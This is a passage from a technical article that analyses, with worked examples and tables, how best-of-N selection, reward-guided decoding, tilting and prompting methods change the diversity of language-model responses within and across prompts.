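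The prediction also depends on how the responses are categorized. A reward model might score stories the same regardless of plot but give higher scores to those in the first person. Best-of-N would then leave the mix of plots unchanged, but nearly every story it selected would be in the first person.

### Why across-prompt diversity can rise or fall

Across-prompt diversity depends on whether the top-ranked responses to different prompts resemble one another. Suppose that 75% of the base model's responses to any story request use the same stock plot, in which a stranger arrives with a letter. The other 25% use a plot that suits only that request. As in the earlier example, the diversity score is the share of pairs whose plots differ.

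| System | Within-prompt diversity | Across-prompt diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Best-of-16, reward favours the request's own plot | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-16, reward favours the stock plot | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Within-prompt diversity nearly disappears in both cases, but across-prompt diversity more than doubles in one and vanishes in the other. Both cases use the same base model and N, so the difference comes entirely from the reward model.

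A reward model that gives high scores to relevant answers should increase across-prompt diversity, because a relevant answer to one prompt is rarely relevant to another. A reward model that gives much higher scores to one tone or layout should reduce it. The same reward model may do both, making responses to different prompts differ more in content and less in style. The net change in a single across-prompt diversity score then depends on whether the score is more sensitive to content or to style.

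### Soft best-of-N

Plain best-of-N always picks the candidate with the highest reward, so one kind of answer can displace the others as N grows. Soft best-of-N weakens the selection by adding a random number to each candidate's reward before picking the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its scale, σ, is in the same units as the reward.

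With Gumbel noise, the system picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(reward/σ). If one candidate's reward is higher than another's by σ, the system is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it. Unlike plain best-of-N, the soft version therefore depends on how far apart the rewards are, not only on their order.

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) wanted to stop an attacker from using repeated queries to find out which human preferences had trained the reward model. They note that their algorithm is the same as soft best-of-N, and they work out its limits. As σ shrinks to zero, it becomes plain best-of-N. As N grows with σ fixed, it approaches a tilted distribution, which multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward/beta), with beta equal to σ, and rescales the results to sum to one.

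To see the effect on the gift example, let outings have a reward of 2, books 1 and vouchers 0. With unlimited candidates, the three methods give:

| Method | Outing | Book | Voucher | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N, σ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 2.56 |
| Soft best-of-N, σ = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.92 |
| Plain best-of-N | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With soft best-of-N, an operator can thus keep adding candidates without eliminating every other kind of answer, but the win rate is lower. Jain and colleagues prove that, if reward errors are normally distributed, the win rate levels off below 100% however many candidates the system draws. For example, if the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals σ, the ceiling is 76%, whereas plain best-of-16 already reaches 94%.

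The limit may also be a poor approximation at typical values of N. For rewards between 0 and 5 and σ = 1, the paper estimates that its error bound begins to shrink at its long-run rate only beyond about 10,000 candidates. Its experiments use mathematics and multiple-choice questions to test whether the method resists errors in the reward model. The evidence that soft best-of-N preserves diversity is therefore theoretical, and a developer who adopts it for that reason should measure the diversity of the responses.

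### The summarisation study of Kirk and colleagues

Kirk and colleagues included best-of-16 in their 2024 study to help show whether the reward model or reinforcement learning was responsible for differences between their supervised model and their RLHF model. The RLHF model was trained using both, while best-of-16 uses the reward model without reinforcement learning.

They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to summarise Reddit posts, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. For best-of-16, they sampled candidates from the supervised model at temperature 0.7. Their three diversity scores measured distinct runs of words, distance between sentence embeddings, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted rather than implied one another.

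Best-of-16 roughly matched or beat the supervised model on the word and embedding scores for diversity across posts, so the researchers concluded that the reward model alone could not explain the RLHF model's lower across-post diversity. They left best-of-16 out of their main comparison of within-post diversity.

An appendix repeats the work with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and raises N to 64. Best-of-64 scored slightly below the supervised model across posts at every size and on all three scores. The table of within-post scores again leaves out best-of-N, but its other figures show how little the across-post scores can reveal. These are the embedding scores for the largest model:

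| System | Within-post diversity | Across-post diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| RLHF model | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Best-of-64 | not in the table | 0.71 |

The RLHF model lost most of its within-post diversity, but its across-post score didn't change. Best-of-64's across-post score of 0.71 is therefore compatible with almost any amount of within-post diversity, as were the pooled vocabulary scores for best-of-2 on watermarked text.

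Temperature further complicates the comparison. The researchers used 0.7 for best-of-16 because its summaries did better in GPT-4's comparisons at that temperature than at 1, but their general procedure for measuring diversity samples at temperature 1. The lower temperature and the selection both reduce the diversity of best-of-16's responses, so isolating the effect of selection would require a comparison with the supervised model at 0.7.

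The study also gives a reason not to rely on KL divergence to control diversity. RLHF training usually includes a penalty for diverging from the supervised model, and when the researchers strengthened this penalty, within-post diversity fell instead of rising. The result doesn't directly apply to best-of-N, because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the size of the divergence does not determine which responses disappear.

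### A per-prompt comparison with images

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compares best-of-N with reinforcement learning for a text-to-image model, where the arithmetic of best-of-N is the same as for text. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reinforcement learning model was a public version of it that other researchers had trained to draw the right objects, colours, counts and positions. For best-of-16, a vision-language model picked the image that best matched the prompt.

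To measure variety, Bhatnagar generated 32 images for each of 398 prompts and computed a Vendi score for each prompt. The base model produced the equivalent of 4.28 different images per prompt, and the trained model 3.08. The trained model's images were less varied on 85% of the prompts.

Some of the base model's variety consisted of mistakes, such as a picture with the wrong number of cups. Bhatnagar therefore repeated the comparison on the 202 prompts for which each model had at least eight correct images. Eight correct images from the base model counted as 2.61 different ones, and eight from the trained model as 2.19. The gap is smaller, but it shows that reinforcement learning also removed some variety among correct images.

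The paper concludes that best-of-N keeps more variety among its correct images. However, the scores are for the base model's candidates, not the images that best-of-16 would return on repeated runs, so whether the conclusion holds depends on how the picker chooses. If it checks only whether an image is correct and chooses at random among the correct ones, repeated runs would return images about as varied as the base model's correct images, and 2.61 would be a good estimate of their variety.

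The vision-language model does more than that, because it also ranks correct images against each other. If it gives higher scores to images with large, centred objects, best-of-16 will return mostly those. Best-of-16 also seems to select for errors that vision-language models tend to miss. A second vision-language model, used as a judge, accepted 35% of the wrong images that best-of-16 had picked, but only 19% of the trained model's wrong ones. Running best-of-16 repeatedly on each prompt would measure the loss of diversity directly. The 32 stored images could give a rough estimate, although outputs that share a pool of candidates are not independent.

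As in the summarisation study, some variety was lost before selection began. Raising the guidance setting of an image model makes it follow the prompt more closely. Bhatnagar set it to 7 because that gave the most accurate best-of-16 images in preliminary tests. The base model produced the equivalent of 4.86 different images per prompt at 4.5, the setting from which the reinforcement learning had started, but only 4.28 at 7. Comparing best-of-16 only with the base model at 7 would miss this earlier loss.

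The experiment also shows that best-of-N can move only so far from its base model. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model had failed in 128 attempts each, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 of them. If the base model draws a correct image once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 can return one at most 1.6% of the time, even if it always picks a correct image when there is one. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, so it can succeed where the base model almost never does, but it can also move much further from the base model's range of responses.

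## Predicting what reward-guided decoding does to the responses to one prompt

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward during generation, so it can change the probability of a plot being set up in the opening sentence as well as the probability of a phrase appearing in the last one. How much within-prompt diversity remains depends mainly on how the system scores unfinished text and whether it then samples or takes the top-scoring option.

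### One step of the token rule

Suppose a story so far reads "The keeper found a", and the base model is choosing among three next words. With a weight w of 1.5, one step of the rule looks like this:

| Next word | Base probability | Reward for the text so far | Base probability × exp(1.5 × reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| body | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
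| key | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The rule multiplies each base probability by exp(w × reward), then divides each product by their total, 3.14, to get the new probabilities. Adding 5 points to every reward in the table would not change the last column, because only the differences between rewards matter. So if a good opening raises the reward of every candidate for a later word equally, that increase does not change their probabilities.

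A greedy system picks "letter" here every time, so its within-prompt diversity is zero. A system that samples from the last column still writes about a body or a key 29% of the time.

Sampling settings can add to the narrowing. The sampled version of the rule that Khanov and colleagues tested keeps only the 10 most likely tokens and uses a temperature of 0.7. Dividing the whole score by 0.7 raises the effective weight on the reward from 1.5 to 2.1 and also sharpens the base model's distribution. In the example, the probability of "letter" rises to 0.83. Without any reward, the same temperature would raise it from 0.50 to 0.57. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of the reward should therefore use two systems that differ only in w.

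### Why the token rule misses the tilted distribution

The tilted distribution, which soft best-of-N approaches as N grows, is also the usual theoretical target for reward-guided decoding. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher average reward. But it is defined over complete responses, and a decoder has to choose one token at a time. To sample from it exactly, the decoder would need this rule:

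```
probability of the next token
    ∝  base probability of the token
       × average of exp(final reward / beta) over all the ways
         the base model might finish the text from there
```

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* and call the log of that average the soft value. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the number of possible endings grows exponentially with the length of the response. Practical decoders therefore replace the soft value with something easier to compute.

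Khanov and colleagues replace it with the reward model's score for the unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues prove that this score could be anything, because a reward model trained only on pairs of complete responses learns to rank complete responses, and its training doesn't determine the score of half a sentence. It could, for example, give every unfinished text a score of zero, and the decoder would then write exactly like the base model until the last token. Real reward models do carry some information about partial text, since Khanov and colleagues' method raised average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the scores to favour the right openings.

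Another substitute is a learned value function. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate model to predict the average final reward if the base model finishes the text. This gives the score of unfinished text a clear meaning, but the average reward differs from the soft value, which is also higher when an opening's possible endings vary widely in reward, because exp(reward/beta) grows fastest for the best endings.

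A two-token example shows the difference. Someone asks for a two-word gift idea, and the base model is equally likely to suggest "surprise party", "surprise visit", "wool scarf" or "wool hat". The rewards are 2, 0, 1 and 1, and beta is 1 (so w is also 1). The average reward is 1 for responses that start with "surprise" and for those that start with "wool".

| System | Surprise party | Surprise visit | Wool scarf | Wool hat | Effective number of answers |
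|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Exact tilted distribution | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| Token rule, value function | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.40 |
| Token rule, partial score favours "surprise" by 2 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.16 |
| Token rule, partial score favours "wool" by 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.77 |

All four steered systems choose the second word the same way, because by then the text is complete and its reward is known. After "surprise" they choose "party" 88% of the time, and after "wool" they choose each of the two possible words equally often. The systems differ only in how they choose the first word. The value function rates the two openings equally, so each stays at 50%. The exact rule gives "surprise" 61%, because the possible gain from "surprise party" outweighs the risk of "surprise visit". The last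 two systems use the same reward model for complete answers and differ only in how it scores the first word on its own, yet one usually suggests a party and the other almost never does.

The value function preserves slightly more diversity than exact tilting here, but it doesn't always. If the base model began with "wool" 70% of the time, the value function would keep that imbalance while exact tilting would partly correct it, and the effective numbers would be 3.34 for the value function and 3.44 for exact tilting.

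Openings matter even more in longer texts. The first few sentences of a story often settle its plot, so a decoder with informative scores for short fragments can remove most plots early. If the scores for partial texts barely differ until the end, the decoder will mainly affect the wording. To predict which will happen, a developer can score a few dozen openings from the base model and check whether the scores differ between plots.

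Rashid and colleagues try to fix the partial scores by training the reward model on truncated responses too. If response A beat response B, they treat the first ten tokens of A as better than the first ten of B, and do the same at other lengths. The difference between two partial scores then reflects how often a response with one beginning beats a response with the other. They prove that the resulting decoder still doesn't sample from a single tilted distribution, because each length of text has its own. Chittepu and colleagues accept the same limitation when they add a safety penalty to the reward. Their guarantee holds for complete responses, and they describe the token-level version as a heuristic.

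### Choosing among blocks

Mudgal and colleagues also apply their value function to blocks of text. The base model generates K versions of the next block, each of, say, 32 tokens. The system keeps the version with the highest predicted reward and repeats the process until the response ends. If the whole response is a single block, this is the same as best-of-K.

Each block brings a new round of selection, so the narrowing accumulates. Suppose a story has four blocks and the base model makes one free choice in each: the keeper is old or young, the night is calm or stormy, and so on. Each option has probability one half, which gives 16 equally likely stories. In every block the reward favours one option, and a story's total reward is the number of favoured options it contains. With K = 4, the systems compare as follows:

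| System | Chance of the story with all four favoured options | Effective number of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 16.0 |
| Best-of-4 on complete stories | 0.23 | 9.0 |
| Best-of-4 on each block | 0.77 | 2.5 |

Both steered systems generate about the same amount of text, but selecting block by block loses far more diversity because the four favoured options can be selected one at a time. Best-of-4 on complete stories yields all four only if a single candidate contains them all.

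The KL bound grows in the same way. Mudgal and colleagues multiply the best-of-K bound by the number of blocks, which raises it from 0.64 to 2.55 nats in the example. Selecting again at each block also explains how they reached rewards similar to best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. When they used response length as the reward, choosing among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. A blockwise system can therefore steer responses strongly even when K is small.

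The experiments measured reward, win rate and KL divergence, but not how much repeated responses vary. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Operators who want to limit how much decoding narrows the range of responses therefore have a reason to prefer longer blocks, although the first text then takes longer to appear.

### Resampling a population of partial responses

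Sequential Monte Carlo generates many partial responses in parallel. The base model extends each one by a token or a block, and the system gives it a weight that depends on how much the extension raised its estimated value. The system then draws the same number of partial responses from this set, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Those with high weights are copied, sometimes several times, and those with low weights tend to be dropped. As Rashid and colleagues explain, Zhao and colleagues used a version of this method to approximate the tilted distribution without summing over every possible ending.

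Copies of a partial story share all the text up to the point where they were made. If one of sixteen partial stories has 15 times the weight of each of the others, it will on average supply eight of the next sixteen. If it has just introduced the letter in the bottle, all of its copies will contain that letter.

Resampling leaves the partial responses with fewer distinct ancestors even when the reward scores them all equally. If sixteen partial responses have equal weights and each place in the new population picks its parent independently, on average between five and six of them leave no copies. After 32 such rounds, any two members of the population have an 87% chance of descending from the same original partial response. Resampling less often or using a larger population slows this loss.

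The effect on within-prompt diversity depends on which texts the operator returns. If sixteen users each get a response from a separate run, the shared ancestry inside each run does not make their responses alike, and the spread should be close to that of the tilted distribution if the population is large enough. If the operator runs the method once and returns all sixteen survivors, many of them may share an opening and a plot. Treating those survivors as independent responses would confuse the effect of the reward with the effect of copying.

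### Tilting compared with best-of-16

Best-of-N and exact tilting can have the same KL divergence from the base model and still change the probabilities of its responses very differently. Suppose first that the base model's rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from their average. Exact tilting multiplies this distribution by exp(reward/beta) and rescales it, which gives a normal distribution of the same width with its average raised by 1/beta. Its KL divergence from the original is half the square of that shift. To match the 1.835 nats of best-of-16, the shift has to be √(2 × 1.835), or about 1.92 standard deviations.

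If the base model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the result is quite different:

| Base rewards | System | Average reward | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Base model | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | Exact tilting | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Normal | Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 0.54 |
| Even, 0 to 1 | Base model | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Even, 0 to 1 | Exact tilting | 0.94 | 0.06 |
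| Even, 0 to 1 | Best-of-16 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

If rewards are normally distributed, tilting gets a higher average reward than best-of-16 and keeps the full spread of rewards, while best-of-16 loses almost half of it. Tilting makes the median response only about 6 times less likely, compared with about 2,000 times for best-of-16. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely. Tilting has no such limit, and it makes a response whose reward is four standard deviations above average about 340 times as likely.

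Tilting therefore keeps more mediocre responses than best-of-16 does, and it produces extremely rare ones more often. If the reward model mistakenly gives its highest scores to some kind of garbled text, tilting can make that text common enough to notice, which best-of-16 could not. Individual responses from tilting may look less like the base model's, even though their rewards are as spread out as they were before tilting.

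The advantage in spread depends on the normal distribution having no upper limit. When rewards have a maximum, strong tilting concentrates responses near it, and if rewards are uniformly distributed, the two methods are almost indistinguishable. Real rewards can be bounded, skewed or clustered, so a developer should plot the rewards of a few hundred base responses before relying on the normal result.

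Responses can also vary in reward without varying much in ideas. In the earlier example, two plots are equally common, and their rewards are normally distributed with averages one standard deviation apart. Best-of-16 returns the favoured plot 86% of the time, leaving 1.49 effective plots. Exact tilting with the same KL divergence returns it 85% of the time, leaving 1.51. Tilting preserves the variation in reward within each plot, but it loses almost as much plot diversity as best-of-16.

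Tilting can also raise diversity. In an example from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a base model gives a politically left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user prefers the neutral answer by one point. With beta at 1, the shares become 77% and 23%, so the effective number of answers rises from 1.38 to 1.72. The researchers consider this shift too small. They prove that, when the reward is limited to a fixed range, the user does best by giving the maximum reward to every response above a certain threshold and zero to every response below it.

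That result also matters for diversity, though the paper's argument doesn't depend on this. With only two reward levels, tilting treats all responses on the same side of the threshold alike, so those above it keep their relative frequencies. If five plots clear the threshold, none will displace the others, whereas an ordinary reward model would keep favouring the highest-scoring one.

### The ARGS diversity score

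The score that Khanov and colleagues call diversity measures repetition inside one response, as explained earlier. Their fuller results for a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model show how little it has to do with repeated draws:

| Decoding method | Score | Same response every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.619 | Yes |
| ARGS, greedy | 0.670 | Yes |
| ARGS, sampled | 0.772 | No |
| Top-k sampling | 0.783 | No |
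| Nucleus sampling | 0.813 | No |
| Contrastive search | 0.824 | Yes |

Contrastive search has the highest score. It penalizes tokens that resemble the text already written, so its responses repeat themselves very little. But it makes no random choices, so it gives the same response each time it receives the same prompt, and its within-prompt diversity is zero. This score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a system to give varied answers to one prompt.

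The same caution applies to the comparison with trained models. On a dataset of Reddit questions and answers, Khanov and colleagues report diversity scores of 0.322 for their greedy method, 0.247 for a model trained with reinforcement learning and 0.096 for one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They conclude that their method does much better on diversity, but the scores support only the claim that it repeats itself less within a response.

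### A measurement with repeated draws

Few published measurements of reward-guided decoding seem to sample each prompt more than once. Rashid and colleagues did so on a small scale, sampling 10 responses to each of 50 prompts from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. They compared every pair of responses to the same prompt with ROUGE-L, which measures how long a sequence of words two texts share in the same order. A lower score means the responses have less wording in common.

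| System | ROUGE-L between responses to one prompt | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling from the base model | 0.230 ± 0.011 | −0.18 |
| DPO | 0.206 ± 0.006 | −0.57 |
| Reward-guided sampling | 0.203 ± 0.008 | 0.21 |

The base model was Zephyr-7B, and the rewards come from a separate test on 100 prompts. Reward-guided sampling had the least repetition between responses, so this experiment shows no loss of within-prompt diversity in wording. The gap from top-k sampling is only 0.027, about twice its uncertainty if the margins are standard errors, and 50 prompts are too few to establish that the difference is real. The comparison isolates the effect of the reward only if both systems sampled with the same temperature and number of candidate tokens.

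A score based on shared wording can't show whether the ideas became more alike. The table also omits best-of-10, which had by far the highest average reward at 1.15, so it can't show whether guided sampling preserves more diversity than selection does.

The study suggests that operators often gain little from greedy choice. On UltraFeedback, the greedy and sampled versions of the researchers' method had the same average reward, 0.21. The sampled version did slightly better on dialogue (−0.88 against −0.97) and on summaries (2.36 against 2.06). Khanov and colleagues, using their own method of scoring partial text, found that the greedy version did better (6.87 against 6.56). Greedy decoding without a reward scored 5.73, so sampling lost less than a third of the greedy version's gain.

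### Sampling the tilted distribution more exactly

If the highest possible reward is known, a simple method samples the tilted distribution exactly. The system draws complete responses from the base model until it accepts one, accepting each with probability exp((reward − highest reward)/beta). In the earlier gift example, where outings, books and vouchers had rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this takes an average of 2.4 draws when beta is 1. If the operator knew only that no reward exceeds 10 and used 10 as the maximum, the average would rise to about 7,000 draws, although the distribution would be the same.

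Madhow and colleagues apply this accept-or-reject test at each step of generation, using an estimate of the soft value. They replace the fixed maximum with a learned one that depends on the text so far. The learned maximum is sometimes too low, which makes the sampling slightly inexact, but the user can set a tolerance that limits how often this happens. On a toy problem with points in two dimensions, the method steered about as strongly as best-of-N with one-seventh as many calls to the base model. On LLaDA, a language model that fills in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, it needed 20% to 40% fewer calls than best-of-N on a fixed prompt.

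Those experiments compare reward and compute use. A bound on total variation distance is more useful for predicting diversity. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. If the distance from the tilted distribution is at most 0.05, each plot's share of the responses is within 5 percentage points of its share under the tilted distribution. The bound is small only when the soft values are estimated accurately, because it magnifies their errors. When the reward divided by beta ranges from −2 to 2, the theorem multiplies the combined error over all steps by about 27.

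*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) reviews several other samplers, which work with complete candidates. For soft best-of-N, the KL error relative to the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates and returns the best, which comes close to exact tilting if rewards are evenly spread. This fits the near-match between tilting and best-of-16 in the second half of the table above.

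The paper's own method adds a second control by raising the base model's probabilities to a power. A power above 1 concentrates the distribution on responses the base model already prefers, and a power below 1 flattens it. The method tunes both controls on a small set of prompts with known correct answers to increase expected accuracy. In the paper's two-answer example, sampling approaches its best accuracy only as the weights grow without limit, and in that limit the system always gives the same answer. This is harmless for a mathematics problem with one correct result, but a developer who tuned the controls for average reward on story prompts could end up with a single plot. The tuning would therefore need a separate requirement for diversity.

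Exact sampling reproduces the tilted distribution, which may itself be narrow. To predict the result for one prompt, a developer can draw a large sample from the base model, group the responses by plot and add up exp(reward/beta) within each group. Each plot's share of the total estimates its share under exact tilting. The estimate is unreliable if a few responses dominate the total, because the tilted distribution then depends on responses so rare that the sample has probably missed others like them.

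## Prompting and the question of what counts as one prompt

Best-of-N and reward-guided decoding keep the prompt the same but change which responses reach the user. Prompting changes the text that the model continues, so every probability can change. It also makes "responses to one prompt" ambiguous, because the user typed only part of the text that the model received.

The request is the text the user typed, and the wrapper is anything the operator adds around it, such as a system prompt, a persona, examples or chat template markers. We can measure within-prompt diversity with both held fixed, or with only the request fixed while the wrapper varies as it does in the running system, and the two measurements can give opposite results.

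### Sixteen personas with one answer each

Suppose an operator writes sixteen personas, and the software puts a randomly chosen one before each request. When the request is for a lighthouse story, each persona leads to its own fixed plot. For example, the model always writes about a shipwreck as a retired sailor and about a disputed inheritance as a tax lawyer.

| Held fixed | Effective number of plots | Share of pairs whose plots differ |
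|---|---|---|
| Request and wrapper | 1 | 0.00 |
| Request only | 16 | 0.94 |

The entropy identity from earlier explains the gap, with the wrapper in place of the prompt:

```
entropy given the request  =  average entropy given request and wrapper
                              + mutual information between wrapper and response

                   4 bits  =  0 bits + 4 bits
```

All the variety comes from the operator's random choice of persona, and none from the model's sampling.

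What counts as one prompt depends on who repeats the request and what changes when they do. If the software picks a new persona for every call, that choice is part of the steered system, and only the request should stay fixed. If it gives each account a permanent persona, a user who presses "regenerate" always gets the same plot, while thirty students with separate accounts get about fourteen different plots in total. If users write their own personas, the persona is part of the prompt. Anyone who reports diversity "per prompt" must therefore say which parts of the prompt stayed the same.

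Judging whether a response is base-like also requires deciding what counts as the prompt. A story in pirate dialect would be a strange answer to a plain request for a lighthouse story, but an ordinary one if the prompt includes a pirate persona. Unlike best-of-N, prompting has no set limit on how much more likely it can make a response. One added sentence can turn something the base model writes once in a million draws into its usual answer.

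### Fixed instructions and chat templates

A fixed system prompt or set of examples gives every request the same wrapper, so both ways of measuring give the same number. The wrapper can raise or lower that number. Two sample stories that both end in a rescue may lead the model to end most of its stories that way, while an instruction to avoid familiar endings may make the endings more varied. A fixed persona can also reduce the between-prompt component, because it gives responses to every request the same voice.

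Most chat systems wrap each request in a fixed chat template that users never see. Its markers show where the user's turn begins and where the answer should start, and developers use the same markers during fine-tuning. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared responses to the same instructions with and without the template. They tested five fine-tuned models on nine tasks. For six of the tasks, they drew 10 responses to each of 512 prompts and measured the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. Diversity was higher without the template in 29 of the 30 comparisons. On one set of short stories, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

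For the other three tasks, the researchers sent one request 1,024 times, asking for a news item, for instance, and computed the entropy of the topics or titles. The bare instruction scored higher in 12 of 15 comparisons. (The paper's formula divides the entropy by its maximum, which would cap the score at 1, but some reported scores exceed 4, so they are probably plain entropies.)

An instruction to be creative, added inside the template, had uneven effects on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

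| Task | Template | Template with "be creative" | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story prompts (distance) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Everyday questions (distance) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| News topics (entropy) | 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Travel suggestions (entropy) | 2.10 | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| Book suggestions (entropy) | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.23 |

The same instruction raised the entropy of travel suggestions above the level under the bare instruction and more than halved the entropy of book suggestions. An operator can't assume an instruction that worked for one kind of request will work for another.

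Yun and colleagues suggest that the markers trigger habits the model learned in fine-tuning. Even "User" and "Assistant" labels without special markers kept diversity well below that of the bare instruction. They also fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same data, one with the template and one without. When each received prompts in its own training format, the copy trained without the template scored 0.53 on story prompts and the other scored 0.42. This supports their explanation, although the gap was much smaller on two other story tasks.

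Removing the template also reduced the model's performance. The small model trained with the template solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems with it and 24% without it. Its success at following checkable instructions fell from 31% to 16%. Some of the extra diversity may consist of responses that ignore the request, since the diversity scores include no quality check. A fair test of any other steering method needs to use the same template for both systems, because the template's effect could otherwise exceed the one under study.

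### Varied personas and random strings

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, tested something close to the sixteen-persona example. They sent each open-ended chat request to the model many times, each time with a different persona from a large public collection. They measured diversity with a quality-gated Vendi score, an effective number of responses that counts only those whose quality exceeds 95% of the average quality the same model reaches on that prompt with ordinary sampling.

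With the open model GPT-OSS 120B and 128 responses per request, prompting with personas produced 4.64 effective responses both at temperature 1 and under greedy decoding, compared with 2.41 for ordinary sampling without personas at temperature 1. Greedy decoding gives each persona one fixed answer, so the greedy system has zero within-prompt diversity if the prompt includes the wrapper, but 4.64 effective responses if the prompt is the request alone.

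The content of the wrapper also affects the score. The researchers tried a random 24-character string as well, and told the model to base any arbitrary choices on it. With 256 responses per request from Claude Opus 4.8, the strings raised the score from 1.84 to 2.89, while personas raised it to 5.54. On GPT-5.5, the strings made almost no difference (2.05 against 1.94), and personas reached 3.22. A persona suggests things to write about, but the model has to turn a random string into a choice itself.

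### Several answers from one call

Another approach is to ask for many answers at once. In list prompting, the user asks the model for a numbered list of, say, 32 different responses. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the user asks for several responses and the model's estimate of each one's probability. Geng and colleagues discard the estimates after the call, so in their version the probabilities affect the answers only through the wording of the prompt.

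The items in a list are not independent draws. The model writes the second answer with the first already in front of it, and the prompt tells it not to repeat itself. The differences between items therefore reflect how well the model follows that instruction, and reveal little about what another user would get. Suppose a model always returns the same eight plots in the same order:

| Pair compared | Share of pairs whose plots differ |
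|---|---|
| Two items from one list | 1.00 |
| The first items of two lists | 0.00 |
| A random item from each of two lists | 0.88 |

If the operator shows users the whole list of plots, each user sees plenty of variety, but everyone sees the same list. If the software returns one plot at random, different users usually get different plots. Anyone measuring the system's diversity has to use whichever method the system uses.

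Greedy decoding separates the variety within a list from the variety between lists. With GPT-OSS on chat requests, the score for list prompting fell from 7.62 at temperature 1 to 4.71 with greedy decoding. The four greedy calls that supplied the 128 responses should all return the same 32 items, so the 4.71 comes from variety within a single list. When 256 responses are collected in lists of 32, they come from only eight independent calls, so a confidence interval that treats them as 256 independent draws will be far too narrow.

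Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared three prompts on open-ended requests from real users. One asked for a single answer per call, one for two different answers, and one for every answer the model could think of. They repeated the calls until they had 50 answers for each request. The averages across their 18 open models were:

| Prompt | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
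|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Diversity coverage is the sum of the different answers' quality scores, divided by the total that 50 different answers of the highest quality would score. Asking for every answer doubled the number of different answers but lowered their average quality, and quality kept falling further down the list. On a second set of questions, the answers from the best model for each prompt were also less than half as long (22.6 against 47.7), so some of the gain may come from replacing full answers with brief suggestions.

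The prompt also changed which model looked most diverse. Liu and colleagues picked the best model for each request under the "all possible answers" prompt, then ran those same models with the one-answer prompt. Their coverage was 14.7%, compared with 18.5% for the single model that did best overall with the one-answer prompt. A ranking of models by diversity is therefore valid only for the prompt used to produce it.

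Draws can depend on one another without any change in the wrapper. Arithmetic sampling lays out all possible responses around a circle, gives each an arc in proportion to its probability, and returns the responses at K evenly spaced points from a random start. With four equally likely plots and K = 4, it returns each plot exactly once, while four independent draws miss at least one plot 91% of the time. Each response, taken alone, still has exactly the base model's probabilities, which is generally not true of an item in a generated list. Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, reorders the vocabulary so that words with similar meanings sit next to each other on the circle. On questions with many acceptable answers, sets of three responses covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of the common human answers than independent draws did. Most of that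 gain came from the even spacing, and the reordering added at most 0.33 points.

This helps a user who sees all three responses together, but not different users whose calls start at separate random points, because their responses are still independent draws from the base model.

### Gacha Decoding

Geng and colleagues take the random choices away from the language model. Gacha Decoding, named after vending machines that dispense random toys, produces each response in several steps:

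1. The model names a few decisions that will shape the response, such as a story's setting or narrator. The researchers used four decisions for chat and stories, and six for image descriptions.
2. For the first decision, the model lists at least 24 options (32 for stories and images), and a random number generator picks one with equal probability.
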